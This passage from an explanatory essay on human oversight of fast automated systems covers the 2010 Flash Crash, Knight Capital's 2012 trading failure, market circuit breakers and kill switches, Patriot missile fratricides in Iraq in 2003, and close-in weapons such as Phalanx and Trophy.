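These percentages understate the sale, because total volume counts a contract again each time fast traders pass it on. Net purchases and sales are a better guide. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while investors building positions bought only about 50,000 net. The gap was about 30,000, and the fund alone had sold 35,000, so the two sides would have been roughly in balance without it. The crash might still have happened, since other investors might also have acted differently, but these figures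 make it hard to dismiss the fund's sale as a cause.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the fast traders' role using records that identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade over four days. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out the 16 most active of those that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. This group never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total on any of the four days, so it could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

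The team also compared changes in these holdings with changes in price, second by second. The relationship was practically the same during the collapse as on the three days before. It changed for slower market makers, some of whom stopped trading. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by competing with other sellers for the remaining buyers.

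A supervisor watching one of the fast programs would have had little reason to stop it, because it was trading as usual and keeping its holdings small, as its owner intended. The danger came from many such programs trading at once alongside a very large seller, and no firm could see this on its own screens.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, argue that trading between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down during the crash. If so, buyers in one market could no longer support prices in the other.

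Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with *spoofing*. A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel before anyone can trade with them. A large block of false sell orders makes it look as though prices are about to fall, so other traders lower theirs. The CFTC alleged that Sarao's program kept up to about $200 million of such orders in the market for more than two hours on May 6, and that the orders contributed to the conditions behind the crash.

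Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home detention. His plea established that he manipulated the market, but not how much he contributed to the crash. He had switched off the program a few minutes before the steepest fall, and his orders were worth about a tenth of what the mutual fund had sold by the time of the pause. They could still have made the market more fragile by discouraging buyers, so his case is compatible with the regulators' account.

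### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was one of the largest US brokers and handled about a tenth of all trading in listed shares. The SEC described its failure in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in this program, Power Peg, originally counted the shares bought or sold for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it would keep sending orders if it was run.

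In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading service at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the marker that had once switched the old function on. A technician installed the new code over several days but missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check. An order carrying the marker would now trigger the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

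The first signs appeared at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when Knight's system began sending staff automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled." It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Power Peg was a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, and someone who recognized the name would have had up to 89 minutes to investigate before any money was at risk.

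When the market opened, the eighth server began sending a continuous stream of orders. It and, later, other servers turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. After 45 minutes, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it mostly did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

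Nobody could have vetoed the trades one by one. There was time to stop the whole program, because 45 minutes is nearly 5,000 times as long as a person needs to choose between two buttons. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened, but they did not know the cause.

The monitoring screen sent no alerts and did not show account limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. On busy days its figures were late and inaccurate. The account also collected positions from several parts of the firm, which made it hard to tell where a position had come from.

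Technicians searched for the fault while the program continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, a natural response when trouble starts just after an update. The previous version contained the fault, so orders reaching those seven servers now set off Power Peg there too.

Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, a neural link that saved a tenth of a second on pressing a stop button would have saved the firm about $17,000. Disconnecting the program after five minutes, without knowing what was wrong, would have saved about $400 million. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they had to decide during the emergency whether to cut off a working part of the business, and they spent most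 of the 45 minutes looking for the cause.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that could have stopped the trading, but nothing connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. At the average trading rate that morning, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. Another Knight trading group had programs that shut down automatically when they exceeded limits on profit and loss, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

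An earlier mistake had given Knight a warning. In October 2011, one of its desks had accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that particular system but did not ask whether others could send mistaken orders. (Faulty updates can also spread between organizations before anyone can stop them, as happens with some security software.)

### Deciding the limits in advance

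For most controls on automated trading, people set a limit in advance and a machine enforces it. The controls differ in what they monitor and how much trading they halt.

| Control | What sets it off | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A large fall in the whole market | Trading in all shares |
| Price band for a single share | An order at a price too far from recent trades | That trade, and sometimes all trading in the share |
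| Pre-trade limit | An order that is too large, duplicated or beyond the firm's means | That order, before it reaches an exchange |
| Kill switch | A person's decision or a preset limit | All orders from one firm or program |

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. US exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the Dow fell 22.6 percent on October 19, 1987. Connault's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* reports that they halted trading only once before 2020, on October 27, 1997. The Flash Crash did not trigger them, because the Dow's fall stopped just short of 10 percent and the threshold at that time of day was 20 percent.

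Regulators later lowered the first threshold to a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500. The index reached it four times in March 2020, early in the pandemic, as Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) records. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes, long enough for people to read the news, talk to colleagues and change what their programs were doing.

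In June 2010, the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual shares. If a share's price changed by 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped on every US exchange for five minutes, so sell orders could no longer move to another exchange during a pause, as Accenture's had. But the breaker took effect only after a trade at a bad price. From 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced it with price bands that block such trades. For example, if a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes, a 5 percent band allows trades only between $38 and $42. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

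Price bands would not have stopped most of Knight's orders, which were sent at ordinary prices. Pre-trade limits are meant for that kind of error. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that are clearly mistaken or would exceed preset limits on credit and capital. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but it had mainly listed its existing controls without considering what would happen if the order program itself went wrong. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule.

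After Knight's failure, US exchanges began to offer kill switches, which cancel a firm's waiting orders and block new ones. Either a person or a preset limit can trigger the switch. A manual switch helps only if someone is prepared to use it before the cause of the problem is clear. WatersTechnology's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers After Black Monday* points out that shutting down a market maker can leave it holding shares whose prices are still moving, and that a quick repair might sometimes do less damage.

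### Too many halts and a warning nobody read

Automatic pauses can interfere with each other. Donohue warned in June 2010 that halting individual shares could disrupt trading in products based on indexes. On August 24, 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese share prices, US shares opened much lower and exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 securities. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares and trade like a single one.

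A market maker values such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. When some of those shares were paused or had not yet opened, that sum was unreliable, so market makers offered less or stayed away. Some funds then traded far below the value of their holdings, which set off more pauses. The pauses gave people time to think but left them without the prices they needed to decide. Exchanges later changed their rules so that trading in a paused security resumes elsewhere only after its main exchange has reopened it.

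A person in the loop can also approve a mistake even with as much time as they want. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the value, which created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the other $189 billion to a program that began to sell.

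Before that, the trader had been shown 711 lines of warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed them all at once, which the system allowed. The program sold about $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader canceled the rest, and prices fell sharply, especially in Sweden. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024. The automatic block stopped more than half of the order without anyone having to judge it, while the warnings depended on a person recognizing one serious error among hundreds of routine messages.

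None of these controls checks whether news is true. On April 7, 2025, a false report that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in its new tariffs spread on social media and television. The S&P 500 jumped by several percent within minutes and fell back after the White House denied the story. The market-wide circuit breakers did not apply because only falls trigger them. Traders who waited for confirmation missed the rise, and many who bought at once soon held shares worth less than they had paid.

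## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot crews engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado bomber and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, and all three men aboard the two aircraft died.

In both cases the Patriot computers classified something friendly or nonexistent as an incoming missile, and soldiers who could have stopped the launch did not. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, later led an investigation into why the crews had relied on the computer.

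### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit side by side at their screens. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), when the radar detects an object, the computer calculates its altitude, speed and path, and uses them to classify it as an aircraft or one of several kinds of missile. If the object is a ballistic missile, which falls along a curved path after its engine burns out, the computer also calculates where it will land. The soldiers see the result as a symbol on the screen.

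The battery also sends the object a coded radio signal. Friendly aircraft carry equipment called IFF (identification friend or foe) that answers automatically. An answer identifies the object as friendly, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may have failed or the battery may lack the right codes.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator approves, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. The interceptor steers itself to the target, but the crew can abort it in flight.

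Ballistic missiles are the main reason for using automatic mode. Iraq's flew at up to three times the speed of sound, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who had traveled with a Patriot battery. At that speed, about a kilometer a second, a missile could cover 15 kilometers in the 15 seconds that a Patriot crew has to veto an engagement. Hawley considers these engagements too complex and too short for people to approve each step, especially if many missiles arrive at once.

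The Army adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else at that altitude to hit by mistake, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted the risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the first batteries entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode.

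That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles. President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had destroyed 41 of 42 Scuds. A congressional panel concluded a year later that it had destroyed no more than 4 of 47. According to Hawley, the Army still came out of the war with great confidence in automatic mode.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF inquiry. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew had reason to think they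 were the target. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired.

The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types used worldwide. A jet descending toward an airfield behind the radar could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

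The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit, and the crew, who had checked the switches, did not know that anything was wrong. The battery could send the encrypted IFF query but had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry listed the missing codes among the causes, although an unencrypted query would have helped only if that part of the Tornado's equipment was still working.

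The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The inquiry found that the crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly if they had had a fuller picture of the air traffic.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it once its path changed. But the crew had been trained to fire early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. They also believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed dangerous.

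Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time for the same decision at less than 10 seconds. The RAF inquiry's figure of one minute is better supported, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The two figures may, however, measure different parts of the engagement.

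The rules of engagement allowed the battery to defend itself without asking permission, and no senior officer gave the order to fire. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed those rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, but Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If the battery was in that mode, the crew's decision may have been to let the launch go ahead.

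### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. Patriot units kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could leave until someone returned a launcher to ready.

By then, crews had been seeing false missiles on their screens for weeks. Riggs was in a battalion's operations center in Kuwait before the invasion when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They told him they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had experienced similar trouble earlier, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice telling them from real ones.

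Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission over Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery told the battalion's command center that it had detected a missile, and the center also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected the track and concluded that a missile was heading for its own position. Each report made the other units more confident. But agreement between radars is weak evidence when the same interference or software can mislead them all.

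According to Riggs's unnamed sources, the second battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that several batteries were tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. The sources say it looked more convincing than any false track the crew had seen.

The officer directing the battle at the command center then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the computer already had a target, so the first available launcher fired. The officer thought he could still decide whether to fire, and either did not know that his order would cause a launch or forgot it under pressure. Central Command's summary says simply that the center ordered the launch of two missiles.

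The crew could have pressed a tab on the screen to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources say the interceptors were launched before anyone had checked. The published accounts describe the time involved only as a matter of seconds.

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had studied Patriot's record in the Gulf War, suggested that batteries placed close together were picking up each other's radar signals. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and in Hawley's reconstruction, an interceptor searching for one with its own seeker found White's aircraft instead.

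About 100 miles to the south, a screen at another battery began showing the second F/A-18 of White's pair as a ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they were farther from the apparent threat and used the extra time to examine the flight data. They held their fire, and the second pilot survived.

The details of that night remain uncertain. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, and his account of the screens relies on unnamed sources. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

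An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had given the order, saying he had enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged the officer in hindsight, and doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, then took away their authority to fire even in self-defense and required specific permission for each engagement. This put a person firmly in the loop, but a ballistic missile can often strike before a crew gets permission to fire. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the new rule went untested. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

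### Why a reliable system was often wrong

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, destroying eight and probably the ninth. The board was more critical of the Army's largely automatic operating procedures and its training of operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

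With so few real missiles, even a very low error rate makes false alarms a large share of all alarms. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the apparent missiles on the screen would be friendly aircraft. A soldier told that the software is right 99.99 percent of the time would probably not expect so many of its alarms to be false.

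The actual shootdowns came to about one in 20,000 flights. They also made up 2 of the 11 US engagements, or 18 percent, which is the more useful figure for a crew deciding whether to fire. Two events are too few to measure the risk precisely, and there were far more false tracks on which nobody fired, numbering in the hundreds according to Riggs.

IFF was supposed to catch such errors. The board found that the encrypted version had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board recommended repairing the equipment and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also found that Patriot batteries exchanged little information with other systems tracking the same aircraft, such as Air Force radar planes.

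### What Hawley's team found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert on a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

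They traced the problem to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without establishing whether people could do it. Tests had repeatedly shown that the software misclassified targets, but developers did not fully correct the faults, and the results did not reach the people who wrote the training. The Army assumed that crews would catch the errors but never tested this.

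Patriot crews trained largely through routine drills. The Army's inquiry criticized this and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley's team concluded that, as a result, crews developed automation bias and accepted the computer's classification without checking it.

A soldier who cannot tell a correct classification from a wrong one has no basis for overruling the system. Hawley therefore describes an automated system with an inadequately trained crew as a "de facto fully automated system." Even in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must approve every launch, an operator who always approves only delays the launch.

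Hawley had warned of this in a 1992 paper, which he wrote after failing to persuade Army developers to be cautious with automatic mode. The 2005 primer on automation in air defense grew out of that paper. He recalls that one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq. This is Hawley's own account, and he had an interest in showing that he was right, but the Defense Science Board similarly concluded that operators needed more control and better training.

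### The remedies and their results

Hawley's team mainly recommended that the Army redesign the system so that people really decided when to fire, and that it develop crews with enough expertise to decide well.

The Army improved the design somewhat by adding a setting called Weapon Safe. According to *Not by widgets alone*, a 2011 Armed Forces Journal article by Hawley, the setting requires an operator to consent explicitly before the battery fires. It replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby. If it had existed on April 2, readying the launchers would not have been enough to fire them.

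The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a truck to a larger coordination center at battalion headquarters, modeled on the command rooms of Navy cruisers. More people with more information might identify targets more accurately, but they would also have to do it fast enough. In a 2006 test of the new center and updated software, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were still far too common. The crews had not reached the required training standard, so it is hard to judge the new equipment from the results.

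Expertise was harder to provide. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, cite estimates that reaching the first level of expertise in a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. Trainees must practice on hard cases, with an instructor who explains what went wrong. Recreating the 2003 incidents in exercises would not be enough, because the next false target might look quite different.

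The team demonstrated this kind of training with soldiers from a Patriot unit, with positive results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they had time to become experts.

By 2017, trainees were learning to question the computer's classifications and practicing on incidents like those in Iraq. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. But training was not much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when they faced situations they had not practiced.

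### Rules set in advance: the comparison with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, can also fire automatically. Commanders set rules beforehand, which the Navy calls doctrine, for what the automation may do. A rule can specify the speed, altitude, direction and identity of the targets it covers, and whether the system may fire at them itself or must wait for a person to approve. A captain expecting low-flying missiles from one coast could allow automatic fire against fast, low objects from that direction and require approval for everything else.

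Patriot gave its crews much less choice than Aegis did. Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence the process. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) attribute much of the contrast between the services to training, procedures and policy, and describe the Army as biased toward the system and the Navy toward the human. They warn that a bias against automation can also cause harm, and Aegis crews too have shot down the wrong aircraft.

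Patriot also followed rules that people had set beforehand, but the criteria that led it to misclassify the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile were meant for any battlefield in the world. An Aegis captain can set rules for a particular stretch of sea and the traffic expected there. Criteria based on Iraq's known weapons, which the RAF inquiry called for, would have brought Patriot closer to this practice.

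Local rules would probably have helped the Tornado more than the F/A-18. In the F/A-18 case, on April 2, the screen showed a ballistic missile, the threat Patriot was in Iraq to counter, so any sensible rule would have allowed the battery to engage it. Only an extra condition, such as a separate check of the target's speed, might have stopped the launch.

After the cruiser Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how to train Aegis crews. Hawley and colleagues report that the researchers recommended practice in ambiguous situations and training for whole teams as well as individuals. A ship also has more people to share the work than the two in a Patriot control station, so the difference in rules cannot by itself explain a difference in results.

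### Did the crews lack time or knowledge?

The F/A-18 shootdown is the strongest case for blaming a lack of time. The crew had only seconds, and the check of the target's speed came too late. The battery to the south had longer to look and avoided the same mistake, but its officers also chose to use that time to check, despite an order to launch.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, so their reaction speed was hardly the problem. They did not know that the system's criteria for classifying missiles were too broad for Iraq, that an aircraft with a broken IFF was returning, or that the symbol on their display would probably change if they waited. Communications and training could have given them most of this information beforehand.

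The best evidence comes from the day after White's death. According to Riggs's sources, the screen at one of the batteries involved showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the crew had lost contact with the command center. The crew had authority to fire in that situation but held back because they no longer trusted the system. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The crew had no more time than before, but they now knew the computer could be wrong. The comparison is not exact, because 15 missiles at once were also harder to believe than one.

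A crew that distrusts the system and waits for certainty may let a real missile through. On March 20, a Patriot battery had shot down a missile over Kuwait that threatened a camp of 4,000 soldiers. To hold fire at the right times, a crew needs to know which classifications to doubt and how to check them quickly.

The published accounts contain no evidence that either crew wanted to send a veto, though a neural link could have sent one slightly sooner. The soldiers who had fired on White's aircraft celebrated when its symbol disappeared from the screen, because they believed they had destroyed a missile.

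## Close-in weapons that fire without waiting for a person

When a Patriot is in automatic mode, its crew has about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Weapons that defend a single ship or tank work at much closer range, against missiles and rockets that nothing else has stopped, and give their operators a few seconds at most. People therefore make most of their decisions beforehand, by choosing whether to switch the weapon on and what it may shoot at.

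### A ship's gun and a tank's launcher

Phalanx is a radar-guided, six-barreled 20 mm gun that the US Navy began installing on its ships in 1980. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a single mounting finds the target, evaluates the threat, fires, checks whether the target is destroyed and stops firing. The US Navy says no other close-in weapon in service does all of this by itself.

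A search radar scans for objects, and the computer works out each one's speed and course from successive echoes. The computer treats an object as a threat if it is coming closer, is flying within a set range of speeds and could still hit the ship. A second radar then tracks the threat while the gun turns and fires, at up to 75 rounds a second in current versions. The second radar also tracks the bullets, so the computer can measure how far they miss and correct the aim.

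Unlike Patriot, Phalanx does not send an IFF query, so a friendly aircraft flying fast and straight at the ship can meet all the criteria for firing. The crew can adjust the speed limits, and built-in stops keep the gun from firing into its own ship. The most important setting is the mode. In standby the gun does not fire, in manual it finds a target and waits for an operator to press a button, and in automatic it fires without waiting.

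Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, protects tanks in a similar way. Radar panels around the vehicle detect incoming rockets and missiles, and a computer calculates whether each one will hit. Trophy fires only at those that will hit. A launcher turns toward the rocket or missile and fires a burst of metal fragments that wrecks the warhead a short distance from the tank.

The crew decides whether Trophy is on. Because the fragments and the exploding rocket can injure soldiers walking beside the tank, commanders have to decide beforehand how close their infantry may come. Trophy shows the crew where the rocket came from, and they choose whether to shoot back.

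### From distance to seconds

The time before impact is the distance divided by the speed. The last column of the table shows how many average choice reactions, at 550 ms each, would fit into that time.

| Threat | Distance | Speed | Time to impact | Choice reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | 2 km | 300 m/s | 6.7 s | 12 |
| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 2 km | 700 to 1,000 m/s | 2.9 to 2.0 s | 5 to 3 |
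| Rocket fired at a tank | 100 m | 300 m/s | 0.33 s | None |

The time window for a veto closes earlier, when the gun opens fire. The gun has to fire before the missile gets very close, because the wreckage of a missile destroyed near the ship can still hit it. If Phalanx picks out a target at 2 km and starts firing at 1.5 km, a subsonic missile covers the 500 meters in between in 1.7 seconds, and a supersonic one in 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. Going by the laboratory averages, a trained operator could nearly always press a stop button in time for the subsonic missile. For the supersonic one, the operator would usually succeed at 700 meters per second and fail more often than not at 1,000.

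That assumes the operator already knows the gun is aimed at the wrong target. Nobody can radio an aircraft and get an answer in 1.7 seconds. A veto is realistic only if the operator was expecting a friendly aircraft from that direction, and then it would have been safer to take the gun out of automatic mode beforehand.

A tank crew has no chance of vetoing the interception of a rocket fired from 100 meters away. Just noticing the rocket and pressing a button would take 231 ms, and by then the rocket would be about 30 meters from the tank. A neural link that removed the 100 ms of movement would cut a choice reaction to 450 ms, which is still longer than the rocket's whole flight. The crew chose to have Trophy on, but it has no part in the decision to fire each shot.

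Ships usually have more warning than the 2 km figure suggests. The distance in kilometers at which a radar can see a low-flying missile over the horizon is roughly

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. For a radar 15 meters above the water and a missile 4 meters above it, that comes to 24 km, or about 80 seconds at 300 meters per second. That is enough time for a crew to switch on a gun, if someone is paying attention.

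In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile fired from Yemen when the missile was about a mile away, according to US officials. At subsonic speed, it would have reached the ship in about five seconds.

### The gun that stayed in standby

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Iraq was at war with Iran, and the pilot apparently mistook the American ship for an Iranian one. Stark's Phalanx never fired. Both missiles hit the ship, and 37 of the crew died.

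Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the US Navy (2018) released a partly censored copy of the report in response to a freedom of information request. His team found that Stark's crew had tracked the fighter continuously once their radar picked it up. The fighter turned toward the ship when it was 30 miles away, and the first missile hit less than five minutes later. The officer in charge of the ship's weapons expected the plane to pass no closer than 11 nautical miles, although this type of fighter could fire an Exocet from 38 nautical miles away. He gave little thought to an attack, and the watch prepared to collect details for a routine report.

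The technician assigned to the Phalanx had left the control room on personal business, and the captain was in his cabin. The weapons control officer's seat was also empty, and the pilot had fired both missiles by the time someone had properly taken it over.

Stark sent its first radio warning when the plane was about 12 nautical miles away, according to an official account quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987). An Exocet covers that distance in a little over a minute. According to a US Naval Institute timeline, a lookout then reported an incoming missile but nobody told the officer in charge, and the crew put the Phalanx into standby only in the last minute or two before the first hit.

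Switching the gun to automatic might not have been enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* notes that the ship did not turn to a position from which its Phalanx could fire. On this class of frigate the gun sits toward the stern, and the ship's own structure keeps it from aiming forward. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp still concluded the ship's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the weapons officer, and both left the service.

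The fault lay with the operators, who had the Phalanx in the wrong mode because they had judged the aircraft harmless. They had minutes to correct it. Leaving the gun in automatic for a whole patrol would prevent this kind of mistake, but the gun would be more likely to fire at something friendly.

### Firing at the wrong target

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of ships that included the American battleship USS Missouri. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot one down. Missouri had also launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated strips that confuses a missile's radar. In the usual account, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four of its rounds hit Missouri, but nobody died.

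If that account is right, the mode and the rules were both at fault. Automatic mode made sense during a missile attack, but nothing in the gun's settings kept it from firing toward a friendly ship. However, chaff drifts slowly, and a gun that targets fast-approaching objects should ignore it, so some people familiar with the incident suspect that an operator fired the burst by hand. No evidence of this has emerged.

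The 1996 accident happened on June 4, during an exercise in which an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target over the Pacific for ships to shoot at. The Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri locked on to the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire while the Intruder was still within the gun's range.

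The main fault was the officer's timing. A person was in the loop, but he approved firing in general and left the gun to select the target. The gun could not tell a friendly aircraft from a target, so its rules could not prevent the mistake. It also fired too fast for a person to stop it in time. Older Phalanx guns fired about 50 rounds a second, so an operator who noticed the error at the first shot and took 550 ms to react would have stopped the gun only after about 27 rounds.

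### Slow drones in large numbers

Drones are a different problem because many fly slowly enough for a person to examine them. The current Phalanx has a camera and an infrared sensor, which the Navy says make it effective against drones, helicopters and small fast boats. *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's manufacturer, RTX, says operators can identify targets on a screen before the gun engages them. The US Army uses a land version against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, which give operators much less time to examine them.

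A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 meters per second takes 40 seconds to cover the last 2 km. If an operator needs 5 seconds to check each target, he or she can easily handle one drone. But if 20 arrive together, the operator can check only eight before they hit. To stop the other 12, the defenders need more operators, a longer warning or a weapon that fires without an operator's approval.

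It is hard to tell from public information how often newer weapons fire without waiting for a person. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, warns that manufacturers describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Its example is the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has advertised it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person must approve each attack, which puts the operator in the loop, though the same hardware could work either way.

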